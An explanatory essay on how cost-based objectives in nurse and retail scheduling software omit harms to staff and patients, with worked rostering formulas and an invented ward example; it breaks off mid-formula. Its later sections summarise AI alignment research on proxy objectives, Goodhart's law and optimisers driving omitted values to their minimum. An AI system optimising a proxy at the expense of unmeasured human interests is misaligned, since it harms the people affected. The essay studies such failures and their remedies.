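# Cost-driven objectives in workforce scheduling software: how they harm staff and patients, and how to prevent it

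## What scheduling software does and how its objective can go wrong

Workforce scheduling software assigns employees to shifts. Hospitals, shops and restaurants give it a list of staff, a set of rules and a forecast of how busy they will be, and it returns a roster of who works when over the coming weeks. There are too many possible rosters to compare by eye, so the software scores them with a formula, called the objective, and searches for the roster with the lowest score.

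Wages, overtime and uncovered shifts are easy to put into such a formula, but lost sleep, childcare, resignations and deaths on a short-staffed ward are harder to include and are often left out. Anything missing from the formula has no effect on which roster the software chooses, so the software can produce schedules that wear out staff or endanger patients while doing exactly what its owners set it to do.

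### How the software spread

In American retail and food service, the software arrived together with just-in-time scheduling, which matches staff to forecast demand hour by hour and changes shifts at short notice when demand moves. The journalist Brigid Schulte, writing in Washington Monthly, dates its spread to around the Great Recession, when companies moved from mostly full-time to mostly part-time staff and began asking part-timers to be available at any hour. Labour was the largest expense a store could control, and programs that combined past sales with the weather forecast offered a way to reduce it. The practice became a national story on 13 August 2014, when the New York Times published Jodi Kantor's *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014), about Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista in San Diego with a four-year-old son. Navarro earned $9 an hour and rarely knew her shifts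 more than three days before the week began, according to Portside's extract of the report. Within two days Starbucks had promised to post hours a week ahead and make its software more flexible, as Hill (2014) reported in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*. *The Grind*, a 2015 survey of Starbucks workers published by the advocacy group Center for Popular Democracy, found that store labour costs still took precedence over stable hours. Other workers also got short notice. Of the 84,000 retail and fast-food workers in the database of the Shift Project, a university research group, 16% had less than 72 hours' notice and two-thirds had less than two weeks'.

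Researchers had been treating nurse rosters as a mathematical problem since the 1970s, but in the English National Health Service (NHS) the push for electronic rostering came from two productivity reviews by Lord Carter, in 2016 and 2018, which recommended it for all clinical staff. The government paid for a £26 million rollout to 68 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, according to its announcement *£7.5 million to digitally schedule shifts and save NHS staff time*. In *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2020), NHS England asked trusts to adopt software that can generate rosters automatically and to publish rosters at least six weeks ahead. In the United States, vendors now sell hospitals AI tools that combine data on appointments, hours already worked, skills and open beds, according to Healthcare Brew. The hospital chain HCA has its own tool, Timpani. Six weeks' notice is much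 longer than Navarro's three days, so findings from coffee shops apply to wards only where hospitals also change shifts late.

### The four stages of staffing

Staffing starts with a forecast of demand, such as customers per hour in a shop, or the number of patients on a ward and how much care each needs. The simplest way to convert demand into staff numbers is a ratio. In the teaching case *Developing Data-Driven 24/7 Nurse Staffing and Shift Scheduling Plans*, a unit with 40 patients and a limit of four patients per nurse needs ten nurses. Most English NHS hospitals use a scoring system, the Safer Nursing Care Tool, in which nurses sort patients by how ill and how dependent they are. Newer programs predict demand by the hour. The intensive-care model in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) triggers a request for extra nurses whenever the forecast need for a coming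 hour exceeds the number already scheduled. Ward managers and senior nurses rightly check such figures against what they see. *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* (Allen, Strange and colleagues, 2025) studied six hospital organisations in England and Wales and found that the scoring tools tended to understate the workload because they left out patient turnover and the work of coordinating care.

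The next step is to set baseline staffing, the number of staff to roster in advance, before any call-ins or cancellations. The software for this is often little more than a calculator. Respicio, Moz and colleagues (2018), in *A computational application for multi-skill nurse staffing in hospital units*, built a spreadsheet for a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. It multiplies the number of patients in each category by the hours of care that national guidelines set, from 3.8 hours a day for the mildest cases to 17.9 for intensive care. It adds 15% for absences and then finds the cheapest mix of nurses and technicians that supplies those hours. Most tools set the baseline at average need, as Saville, Monks and colleagues (2020) note in *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing*, which leaves others to find cover on busy days. In the organisations that Allen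 and colleagues studied, ward managers and senior nurses proposed the baseline, and general managers and directors of finance and human resources reviewed it before the executive director of nursing signed it off. One matron saw little point in the exercise, expecting to be told there was no money whatever the data showed.

Next, someone has to assign named people to shifts, the step that software can take over almost entirely. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program on trial in six wards of a Japanese hospital. A ward there has 15 to 40 nurses, and the program can give each nurse one of eight work shifts or one of two kinds of day off on each of 28 days. For 30 nurses, that makes 10^840 possible rosters before any rules apply. The head nurse reviews the result in a browser and changes anything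 unsuitable. In the NHS, two people approve each roster, first its creator and then a senior clinician.

The last stage is adjusting staffing on the day, as patients arrive or go home and nurses fall ill. Someone has to call staff in, cancel shifts, offer overtime or ring an agency. Mensik, in *What every nurse should know about staffing*, says this stage covers the next 24 hours, or 48 before a weekend. In some American hospitals a central office makes these decisions, and in others the nurse in charge of the unit does. Software can show where the gaps are, but people still do most of the work. Only one of the six organisations in England and Wales had live data on workload. In another, a senior nurse on call toured the wards with pen and paper from seven o'clock and hoped to finish by half past nine.

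Staff can also refuse assignments. Indiana University Health, a network of 16 hospitals, used to decide at about 5 am each day which nurses to send to another site, and hardly any agreed to go. *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement system, in which nurses get tentative assignments two weeks ahead and managers can revise them each morning if they pay a cancellation fee or a premium for an emergency move.

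Problems at one stage of scheduling often start at an earlier one. In *Beyond ratios*, Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2021) simulated hospitals that set their baseline staffing at 80% of average demand and relied on same-day staff to fill the gaps: nurses from quieter wards, then the hospital's own pool of temporary staff, then agencies. These hospitals spent less on staff, but mainly because many gaps stayed open. Anyone looking only at the day itself would have blamed the agencies for gaps that began with the low baseline.

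### Seven terms

Arguments about a bad roster go more quickly when both sides use the same words.

| Term | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | A rule that every acceptable roster must obey | No nurse works a morning shift straight after a night shift |
| Soft constraint | A rule that a roster may break at the price of a penalty | Avoid a single working day between two days off |
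| Weight | The number that says how much one breach adds to the objective | Each isolated working day adds £20 |
| Objective | The formula whose value the software tries to make as small (or as large) as possible | Wages plus £20 for every isolated working day |
| Proxy objective | An objective that stands in for what people want because it is easier to measure | Monthly labour cost, in place of good staffing |
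| Omitted cost | A harm or expense that a roster causes and the objective does not count | A nurse resigns after months of late finishes and early starts |
| Specification failure | A bad result from software that did what its objective and constraints said | The cheapest permitted roster puts an exhausted nurse on the ward |

Suppose two rosters both obey every hard constraint. The first costs £10,000 in wages. The second costs £9,900, but six times it brings a nurse back for an early shift after a late one (a "quick return"). If the objective counts only wages, the software picks the second roster. If the objective also adds £50 for each quick return, the second roster scores £10,200 and the software picks the first. At £10 each, the second scores £9,960 and the software still picks it. Including a harm in the objective therefore changes the choice only if its weight is large enough.

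Real penalties are more elaborate. The Yamanashi program squares the size of many breaches, so one shift that is two nurses short counts as much as four shifts that are one nurse short. When the ward has too few nurses for any roster to satisfy every hard constraint, a switch lets the program break some of them and produce a roster anyway.

NHS Wales (2026) warns its managers that a roster's compliance with the rules and the contracts does not assure safe staffing. The people who approve rosters may also have only proxies for quality to go by. According to *Roster Analyser SOP* (Miah, 2026), approvers at East London NHS Foundation Trust see the roster's cost against the budget, warnings about unfilled shifts and missing skills, and a weather picture that ranges from blue skies to thunderstorms. The fairness measure consists of the percentage of staff who requested shifts and the shifts that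 break a rule. The same two nurses could get every bad weekend without affecting either figure.

Even careful developers can leave things out. For about a year, the Yamanashi team produced a roster every four weeks, showed it to a head nurse and corrected the model wherever the nurse found something unacceptable. Much of what head nurses know about rosters became clear only when they saw one that was wrong. The team still calls its model "inherently incomplete".

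### Telling a specification failure from its neighbours

If a night shift has four nurses for patients who need six, the software's objective may be at fault, but there are three other possible causes. A hospital that misidentifies the cause will pay for a fix that doesn't solve the shortage.

The forecast may have been wrong. Comparing the patients the program predicted with the patients who came will usually show whether it was, and the remedy is better data or some spare staff. Susan Lambert of the University of Chicago, who co-wrote a study of scheduling at the clothing chain Gap, told Schulte that much of the instability in shops comes from events missing from the forecast, such as surprise deliveries and last-minute promotions. But every forecast is sometimes wrong, and the objective should allow for that. The intensive-care model mentioned earlier has separate costs for employing a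 nurse, for being one short and for having one too many. If a hospital sets the cost of being short too low, small forecasting errors will repeatedly leave its wards short, which is a specification failure even though each shortage looks like bad luck.

The solver, the part of the program that searches for the best roster, may also have missed a better one. No known method solves nurse rostering quickly in every case, so many programs stop at a good roster rather than the best. One way to check is to have the program score the roster the head nurse would have preferred. If that roster scores better than the program's own, the search was poor, and more computing time or a better algorithm will help. If it scores worse, the formula ranks rosters differently from the head nurse, and a stronger solver would only follow the formula more closely. If the program rejects it outright, the hard constraints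 need checking. The head nurse isn't always right, but the test shows whether to examine the search, the formula or the constraints.

The remaining possibility is that somebody wanted four nurses. David Sciaudone, who managed a Sears car-repair centre in Connecticut, told Schulte that his supervisors ordered him to send people home whenever the garage went quiet and threatened his job if he ran over budget. The supervisors wanted those cuts, so a faulty formula was not to blame. Bob Clements, the president of the workforce-management consultancy Axsium, likewise holds the retailer responsible because it chooses the settings; companies in Europe and Australia run some of the same programs with different settings. If an analyst at a firm like this added a penalty for cancelled shifts, the firm would probably remove it at the next budget round. The remedy has to come from people who can change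 what the employer wants or is allowed to do, such as a board, union, regulator or legislature.

Outsiders can't easily tell this last case from a specification failure, because employers often don't know what understaffing costs them. Saravanan Kesavan of the University of North Carolina, who also worked on the Gap study, points out that understaffing can be expensive and hard to measure, while overstaffing may cost less but is easy to see. If a manager would pay for six nurses instead of four once the omitted costs were counted, the problem is one of specification, and measuring those costs will help. Better measurement will change little if the manager would still want four. Gap is an awkward example because its randomised trial found that steadier schedules raised sales, yet the company left its scheduling practices as they were when the trial ended.

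## Writing out the objective of a nurse roster and listing what it leaves out

Finding out whether a flawed formula caused a bad roster requires reading the formula. Researchers have published many formulas for nurse rosters, and most have the same basic parts.

### The problem in symbols

A nurse roster specifies whether each nurse works each shift, on each day, in each role. The software stores each of these decisions as a variable that equals 1 if the nurse is assigned and 0 if not.

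x(n, d, s, k) = 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d in role k, and 0 if not

Here n stands for a nurse, d for a day, s for a shift such as early, late or night, and k for a role that requires a particular skill, such as head nurse. A ward with five nurses, three kinds of shift and two roles has 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of these variables each week.

Hard constraints rule out most combinations of ones and zeros. A basic model has four, in which the sign Σ means "add up":

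- Nobody works two shifts in a day. For each nurse and day, Σ x(n, d, s, k) ≤ 1, adding over all shifts and roles.
- Every shift has enough people. For each day, shift and role, Σ x(n, d, s, k) ≥ m(d, s, k), adding over all nurses. The number m(d, s, k) is the minimum that the ward will accept.
- Nobody fills a role without the skill for it. If nurse n lacks the skill for role k, then x(n, d, s, k) = 0 for every day and shift.
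- Nobody starts early after finishing late. Leaving roles aside, x(n, d, late) + x(n, d + 1, early) ≤ 1, so at most one of the two can be 1.

Many rosters may still pass all four tests, and the objective ranks them:

F = Σ wᵢ × bᵢ

F is the roster's total score, and i indexes the soft constraints. For constraint i, bᵢ is the size of the breach and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the preferred staffing on a ward is six nurses per shift. The breach is 1 if five are present and 0 if six or seven are.

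The minimum and desired numbers of nurses are inputs to the formula, chosen by whoever set the baseline staffing. If those numbers understate the workload, as the scoring tools in Allen and colleagues' study tended to, a roster can have no staffing breaches and still leave patients without enough nurses.

### A published objective, scored by hand

In 2014 and 2015, fifteen teams competed to write the best program for rostering nurses. Their programs had to fill rosters of four or eight weeks, one week at a time, for wards of up to 120 nurses. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules. The hard constraints are the four above, except that each test case has its own list of forbidden shift sequences. The soft constraints and their weights are as follows.

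| Breach of a soft constraint | Points |
|---|---|
| A shift has fewer nurses with a given skill than the optimal number | 30 per missing nurse |
| A nurse works too many or too few days in a row | 30 per day |
| A nurse works too many or too few shifts of the same type in a row | 15 per day |
| A nurse has too many or too few days off in a row | 30 per day |
| A nurse works a shift after asking not to | 10 per shift |
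| A nurse whose contract promises whole weekends works only one day of a weekend | 30 per weekend |
| A nurse's total number of shifts is outside the contract's limits | 20 per shift |
| A nurse works more weekends than the contract allows | 30 per weekend |

The rules come with a small test ward of five nurses. One of them, Sara, works part-time and has asked for Thursday off. The early shift that Thursday should have one nurse, but its minimum is zero, so the rules allow it to be left empty. Suppose nobody else is free, and Sara is off on Wednesday and Friday.

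If Sara works the shift, the refused request adds 10 points. Her contract sets a minimum of three working days in a row, and a lone Thursday is two short of that, which adds 2 × 30 = 60. Early shifts should come in runs of at least two, so a single one adds 15. The total is 85 points, perhaps more if the Thursday also splits her days off into runs that are too short, compared with 30 points for leaving the shift empty.

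So the formula favours the empty shift. This is a toy ward that the organisers supplied for testing and debugging, and a real hospital would set a higher minimum. But hard minimums are often low in practice too. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) describes a typical one as at least one physician on a ward, with a higher desired level that the roster can miss if it takes a penalty. Between those two levels, the number of physicians available to patients depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted.

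The weights also determine how much each problem counts against the others. One missing nurse adds as much to the score as three refused requests, one split weekend, or one working day too many in a row. Filling a gap therefore lowers the score if it means refusing two requests for days off, but raises it if it means refusing four. A missing head nurse adds the same 30 points as any other missing nurse, and a gap at three in the morning adds the same as one at noon.

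In a sample score sheet for the five-nurse ward, a four-week roster totals 1,695 points. Eight gaps where a nurse is missing account for 240 of them, and seven refused requests account for 70. Filling three of the gaps would improve the score more than granting all seven requests. Most of the points come from runs of work that are too long or too short (465), badly sized runs of days off (330), and nurses with too many or too few shifts in total (320).

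The organisers based the weights on the academic literature and aimed to balance simplicity and realism, according to *The Second International Nurse Rostering Competition*, by Ceschia, Dang and colleagues. The wards are artificial, though the organisers modelled them on realistic patterns. This is good enough for comparing algorithms, since every team works with the same wards and weights. But the weights aren't evidence that a missing nurse does three times as much harm as a refused day off, and a hospital that copied them into its own software would adopt that ratio without anyone having checked it.

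### What other objectives count

The competition's formula has no term for wages, and neither do most published scheduling models. *Personnel scheduling* (Van den Bergh, Beliën and colleagues, 2012) surveys 291 articles from all sectors. Almost three quarters of the technical papers have a hard constraint on coverage. The survey's tables list 100 papers that count personnel costs and 34 that count overtime. Only 55 include any term or rule for balance between workers, such as an equal share of weekends. According to the survey, cost attracts interest because labour is the largest direct expense for many companies, so a schedule that cuts it by a few percent is worth having.

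Researchers were already weighing employees' preferences against coverage in nursing models in 1976. *Operational Research* (2023), an overview of the field, still defines the rostering problem by its coverage constraints, then adds that preferences are typically considered as well.

Fairness is harder to count because researchers mean different things by it. Fuchs, Schimmelpfeng and Brunner (2025), in *A roadmap for integrating fairness in personnel planning and scheduling in hospitals*, searched for hospital scheduling papers with words like "fair", "equal" or "balance" in the title, abstract or keywords. They read 98 promising ones in full and rejected 48 for not discussing fairness explicitly and adequately. Even papers that do discuss it can use the word for very different rosters. Six physicians could share 18 night shifts at three each, or the two seniors could work none while the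 two juniors work four each and the two residents five each. Fuchs and colleagues count both rosters as fair, under different concepts of fairness. A vendor's claim that its software is fair therefore means little unless the vendor specifies what the software equalises and among whom.

These models mostly account for tiredness by limiting consecutive shifts and which shift may follow which. Rest within a shift gets less attention. George Dantzig's model from the 1950s could schedule meal breaks, but Van den Bergh and colleagues found that later papers often left breaks out. They cite an earlier count by Thompson and Pullman, who found that only 18% of 64 papers scheduled rest breaks.

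The objective usually accounts for patients only through the number of nurses. The survey's table of financial terms has rows for wages, overtime, casual staff and travel, and it lists missed phone calls and missed production under "other costs", but it has no row for harm to patients. That is unsurprising in a survey that also covers call centres and airlines, but hospital models also use staffing numbers in place of harm to patients. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) defines one of its objectives, "clinical and service inadequacy", as weighted shortages of nurses and robots. The weights do vary by ward, time and skill, so a missing critical-care nurse can count for much more than missing general support.

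That model has a second objective for the burden on staff, which includes overtime, night work, disliked assignments and the gap between the heaviest and lightest workloads. Its night-work term adds up the night assignments of all nurses. Ten nights worked by one nurse therefore count the same as one night worked by each of ten nurses, and only the workload term could distinguish the two rosters. Someone who saw "night work" in a list of terms might easily assume that the software protects individual nurses from too many nights.

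For the system at the University of Yamanashi Hospital, Nabeshima and colleagues sort the penalties into priority levels instead of trading them off at fixed rates. The program minimises the top level first and uses each lower level only to choose between rosters that tie on everything above it. In their tests, staff preferences came first and daily staffing third. For 60% of the 50 test cases, no roster could satisfy every hard constraint, and the program then relaxed the constraints in the same order of priority. It would leave any number of shifts short before it refused a single request. Under the competition's formula, refusing four requests is worse than leaving a shift one nurse short. Wards have to choose between granting requests and filling shifts every week, and these two formulas, both written by experienced researchers, lead to nearly opposite choices.

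As far as anyone has measured, little of this reaches real wards. Kellogg and Walczak (2007), in *Nurse Scheduling*, combined research articles, an industry database, and email and telephone surveys, and found that hospitals had implemented only 30% of the systems in the articles. Academics had very little involvement in the systems that vendors sold. The figure is old, but the situation for doctors' rosters looks no better. Most models for doctors' rosters fit a single hospital or department, as Meier and colleagues point out, and few are in everyday use. Their own model is meant to be general. Hospital staff can set its rules and penalties on a web page, and one cardiology department uses it routinely.

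The surveys describe the objectives researchers use, which may differ from those in commercial products. A hospital buying software therefore needs the vendor's own list of objective terms and their weights, including any terms switched off by default.

### Finding the omissions

To find what a formula leaves out, it works better to start with the people the roster affects than to read the formula, which shows only what it includes. An analyst can list everyone whose life the roster changes, including those who never see the software, and write down how a good roster and a bad one would differ for each of them. The analyst can then check whether a hard constraint or a penalty responds to each difference.

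If it is unclear whether the objective includes something, you can test this by changing only that thing in a finished roster and having the program score both versions. If both are legal and the scores are equal, the objective omits it. For example, the seven refused requests on the competition's sample score sheet add 70 points whether they are spread over all five nurses or all fall on Sara, because the formula penalizes each refusal but adds no penalty for always refusing the same person.

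Here is the procedure applied to the competition's formula.

| Who | What the roster changes for them | What the formula contains |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | How many nurses are on the shift | A hard minimum, and 30 points for each nurse below the optimal number |
| Patients | Whether they see the same nurses from day to day | Nothing |
| Nurses | Time to sleep between shifts | Forbidden sequences, such as late then early, and limits on runs of shifts |
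| Nurses | Whether the same person keeps losing out | Nothing on refusals; a limit on weekends, but the count restarts at zero in each planning period |
| New nurses | Whether they work beside a mentor | Nothing |
| Nurses' families | Evenings, school days and weekends together | Whole weekends if the contract promises them; otherwise only what the nurse requests |
| Head nurse | Time spent repairing the roster when someone falls ill | Nothing |
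| Employer | Wages, agency fees and resignations | Only limits on each nurse's total shifts |

Some of these gaps are reasonable in a contest. For example, the number of nurses is fixed, so there is no hiring decision to make. In software for a ward, someone with the authority to do so needs to decide how to handle each gap. The hospital might add a rule or a penalty, deal with the matter at another stage of staffing, or accept the omission and record why.

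Yamanashi's model fills several of the gaps. It has a term for recommended pairs, such as a mentor and a novice, and it keeps a record of past shifts so that nurses can share the unpopular ones fairly over time. When someone falls ill, the program is designed to leave the rest of the roster as it was, because a head nurse may have to confirm every changed shift with the person who works it.

Each term on the list also needs checking against the working program. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026), which describes a system for a municipal water utility, reports three terms that a manager would probably tick as covered after reading only their names. Penalties for refusing requested days off are not active in the objective, so any protection for those requests must come from the hard constraints. The term for holidays and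 closures uses a different variable from the one for effective staffing, so it does not directly minimise effective staffing on those days. The third term compares how often people do duty at branch sites, without adjusting for their type of employment or how long they were active during the period, so someone who joined halfway through could look as if they had done too little.

### Why the list stays unfinished

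Even a careful team will miss things, as the Yamanashi project shows. Nabeshima and colleagues started with a typical formulation for Japanese hospitals, and head nurses told them what to add or drop. They then worked on the obstetrics and gynaecology wards, which have particularly strict requirements, and began the year of corrections every four weeks. The current model has ten kinds of hard constraint and nine kinds of soft constraint, written as about 100 rules of code.

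Two of the nine soft constraints came from complaints by nurses who had worked with the system. Some wanted to avoid especially demanding shift patterns, and others wanted consecutive days off and night shifts shared more evenly. The team added one term to place weekly rest days next to requested leave, so that nurses get a longer break, and another to spread the workload evenly, including weekends and public holidays off. These are ordinary requests, but the competition's formula also lacks both terms, and a head nurse can review many rosters without knowing how it feels to work one.

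The nurses also reported benefits that no term in the model represents. They worked with a wider range of colleagues, and they found it easier to ask for leave because they no longer worried about the trouble it would cause the head nurse. Some nurses had probably been holding back requests under the old manual system, and a count of refused requests would not have included those.

A list that is complete for one ward may also be wrong for the next. *Nurse Rostering Problems*, a survey of the early literature, notes that constraints and objectives vary between hospitals, and at Yamanashi they vary within one building. The intensive-care unit there allows six working days in a row, but only five for new hires, who must also be given equal numbers of night shifts. For *Addressing real world challenges in nurse rostering*, Bodvarsdottir (2021) worked closely with practitioners in Region Zealand,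 Denmark, and likewise found practical problems that researchers had often overlooked.

This is why Nabeshima and colleagues call their formulation incomplete and let head nurses correct its results. A head nurse can lock the parts of the roster that are right, clear the parts that are wrong and run the search again. If head nurses keep making the same change, the model probably lacks a term for it. Patients can't correct the roster, and the team reports feedback only from nurses. An omission that harmed patients would be discovered only if a nurse noticed the harm and connected it to the roster.

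## Why a better optimiser can make an omission worse

An omission from the cost formula may do little harm when the software searches badly. A weak program considers few rosters, and the one it picks may leave a ward with a spare nurse because the program never found the cheaper roster without one. Better software finds more of the savings, and some of them worsen outcomes the formula leaves out.

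### An invented ward

This example uses a fictional ward and made-up prices. A day shift needs six nurses with probability 0.5, seven with probability 0.3 and eight with probability 0.2, and the hospital has to publish the roster before it knows how many it will need. A rostered nurse who works costs $600. If the ward needs more nurses than the hospital rostered, the hospital calls in the extra nurses at $750 each. If it needs fewer, the hospital cancels the surplus shifts and pays nothing for them. The software's objective is the expected cost of labour.

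Suppose first that the hospital can fill every call-in. With six nurses on the roster, the shift costs $3,600 if six are enough, $4,350 if the ward needs seven and $5,100 if it needs eight. The expected cost is

0.5 × 3,600 + 0.3 × 4,350 + 0.2 × 5,100 = $4,125.

The same calculation gives $4,050 for seven nurses and $4,020 for eight, so the software rosters eight. Patients always have enough nurses. But the hospital cancels two shifts on half of all days and one shift on another 30%, an average of 1.3 a day. The nurses lose that pay at short notice.

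Now suppose the hospital can fill only 60% of call-ins and pays nothing for those it can't fill. Rostering six nurses costs $3,600, plus $750 for each filled call-in. With an average of 0.7 call-ins, 60% of them filled, the total averages $3,915. Rostering seven costs $3,990 and rostering eight still costs $4,020, so the software rosters six. It cancels nobody's shift, but the ward is 0.28 nurses short on average. If each call-in succeeds or fails independently, the ward is missing at least one nurse on about one day in four.

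| Nurses rostered | Cost if every call-in is filled | Cost if 60% are filled | Shifts cancelled per day | Nurses short per day if 60% are filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $4,125 | $3,915 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 7 | $4,050 | $3,990 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 8 | $4,020 | $4,020 | 1.3 | 0 |

The same objective harms staff in one case and patients in the other. On a day when the ward needs one more nurse, having her on the roster costs $600, while leaving her off costs $750 multiplied by the chance of filling the call-in. The two costs are equal when that chance is 80%, so the software rosters eight nurses at 81% and six at 79%. If a few nurses stopped answering their phones, the harm could shift from staff to patients without anyone changing a setting.

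A cruder planner would do less damage here. Someone who staffs to the average need of 6.7 nurses, as most tools do, would round up to seven. When every call-in is filled, the optimiser saves $30 a day compared with this planner but cancels 0.8 more shifts, so the hospital saves $37.50 for each extra cancellation. When 60% are filled, the optimiser saves $75 a day but leaves the ward another 0.2 nurses short, a saving of $375 for each missing nurse. The optimiser also avoids some call-ins in the first case and cancellations in the second. Even so, a cancelled shift probably hurts a nurse by more than $37.50.

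Better information can do the same harm as better search. If a program wrongly assumed that every call-in would succeed, it would roster eight nurses on the 60% ward, and the ward would never be short. With the true rate from the hospital's records, it would roster six. It would then predict costs more accurately and save $105 a day, but patients would have fewer nurses. The hospitals that Griffiths and colleagues simulated saved money in much the same way. Adding penalties for cancelled shifts and missing nurses to the objective can change the result in both cases. So can a law that makes employers pay for cancellations.

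### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy objective that mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

- The person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A function C measures how much they use up between them. It rises with every attribute, and only states of the world with C ≤ 0 are possible.
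- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The machine keeps improving the proxy as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

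This need not be bad overall, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem covers when they do not. If an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person below any given level of utility, however low. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every algorithm exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

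Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy this, along with some technical conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. This is roughly how much utility the person gets from one more unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the first trades the machine makes may be worthwhile, but later ones give up more than they gain.

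Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The proxy is then highest with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. Moving from the best mix to this one raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

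When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started the system from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This happened whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. A hospital that ran its pilot during the rise would conclude that the software worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A rostering program under this rule could save money only in ways that left rest, notice and cover unchanged. But the hospital would need a complete list of what had to stay the same, which it never has. They accept that the rule would be hard to implement for a large and unknown set of attributes.

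The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At regular intervals, the person reviews what has happened and either supplies a new proxy or switches the machine off. Regular revision alone doesn't guarantee improvement, since the machine could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, meaning that whatever it takes from unmentioned attributes goes to mentioned ones. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the time, small improvements in the proxy then also improve utility. Repeating the process gives steady progress, provided the machine changes things slowly compared with how quickly people react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but only if the assumptions behind both hold.

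The Yamanashi team's year of corrections closely resembles the second remedy. A head nurse can see a bad run of nights in a roster and have it fixed before anyone works it. Exhaustion that makes a nurse resign after six months is harder to catch, because by then the program has produced six or seven rosters.

### Newer theory on proxy objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies leave out some attributes. Neth objected in 2026 that a proxy could instead include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues studied proxies of that kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They consider the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. However much people dislike one of these states, some objective that rises with every attribute will still lead the machine towards it. In their example,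 a restaurant's software is built to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it can still end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

Including every omitted cost in a roster's objective doesn't guarantee a good roster, because the weights can still be wrong. The £10 penalty for quick returns, for example, was too small to change the software's choice. But Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, not how often people would write one. A complete objective also has an advantage over an incomplete one, because the software never sacrifices something people value for no gain at all.

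A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal can make it optimal to stay there and never go on to the final one. Filling shifts is an intermediate goal of this kind. A formula that rewards every filled shift, regardless of who fills it, may score a shift worked by an exhausted nurse above an open shift that would have prompted someone to find a rested one.

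*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find out in advance how much optimisation is too much for general-purpose AI, and that there must therefore be a limit on how hard such systems optimise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Rostering is easier because a hospital can simulate its own staffing rules and count the cancelled shifts and missing nurses before adopting the rules, as in the table for the invented ward. The warning applies to the harms the hospital can't count in advance.

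*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a capable enough machine with almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the machine's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The planner who rounds up to seven nurses fits this pattern. But random behaviour is also safe under these conditions, on the grounds that an untrained robot just falls over. Random rosters are dangerous because they would leave some nights with no nurses, so a hospital can't protect its patients by buying weak software.

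Cross and colleagues point to a different kind of limit, the quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. A ward may have thousands of rosters within 1% of the lowest cost, and one picked at random from these would be less likely than the cheapest to cut back on everything the objective leaves out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that some proxies stay harmless and that stronger optimisation doesn't always hurt, since the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. It also warns that a past correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. A hospital might find, for example, that its cheapest months were also its safest. If people wrote those rosters, those months may have been safe and cheap because there were few patients, and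 the finding gives little idea of what will happen once software looks for cheap rosters every month.

### Jobs with several tasks

Economists worked out much of this for human workers decades ago. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that because people have limited attention, a bonus for one task draws attention away from others. The bonus should therefore be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure.

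In their model, when only the first of two tasks can be measured, the best bonus for it is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

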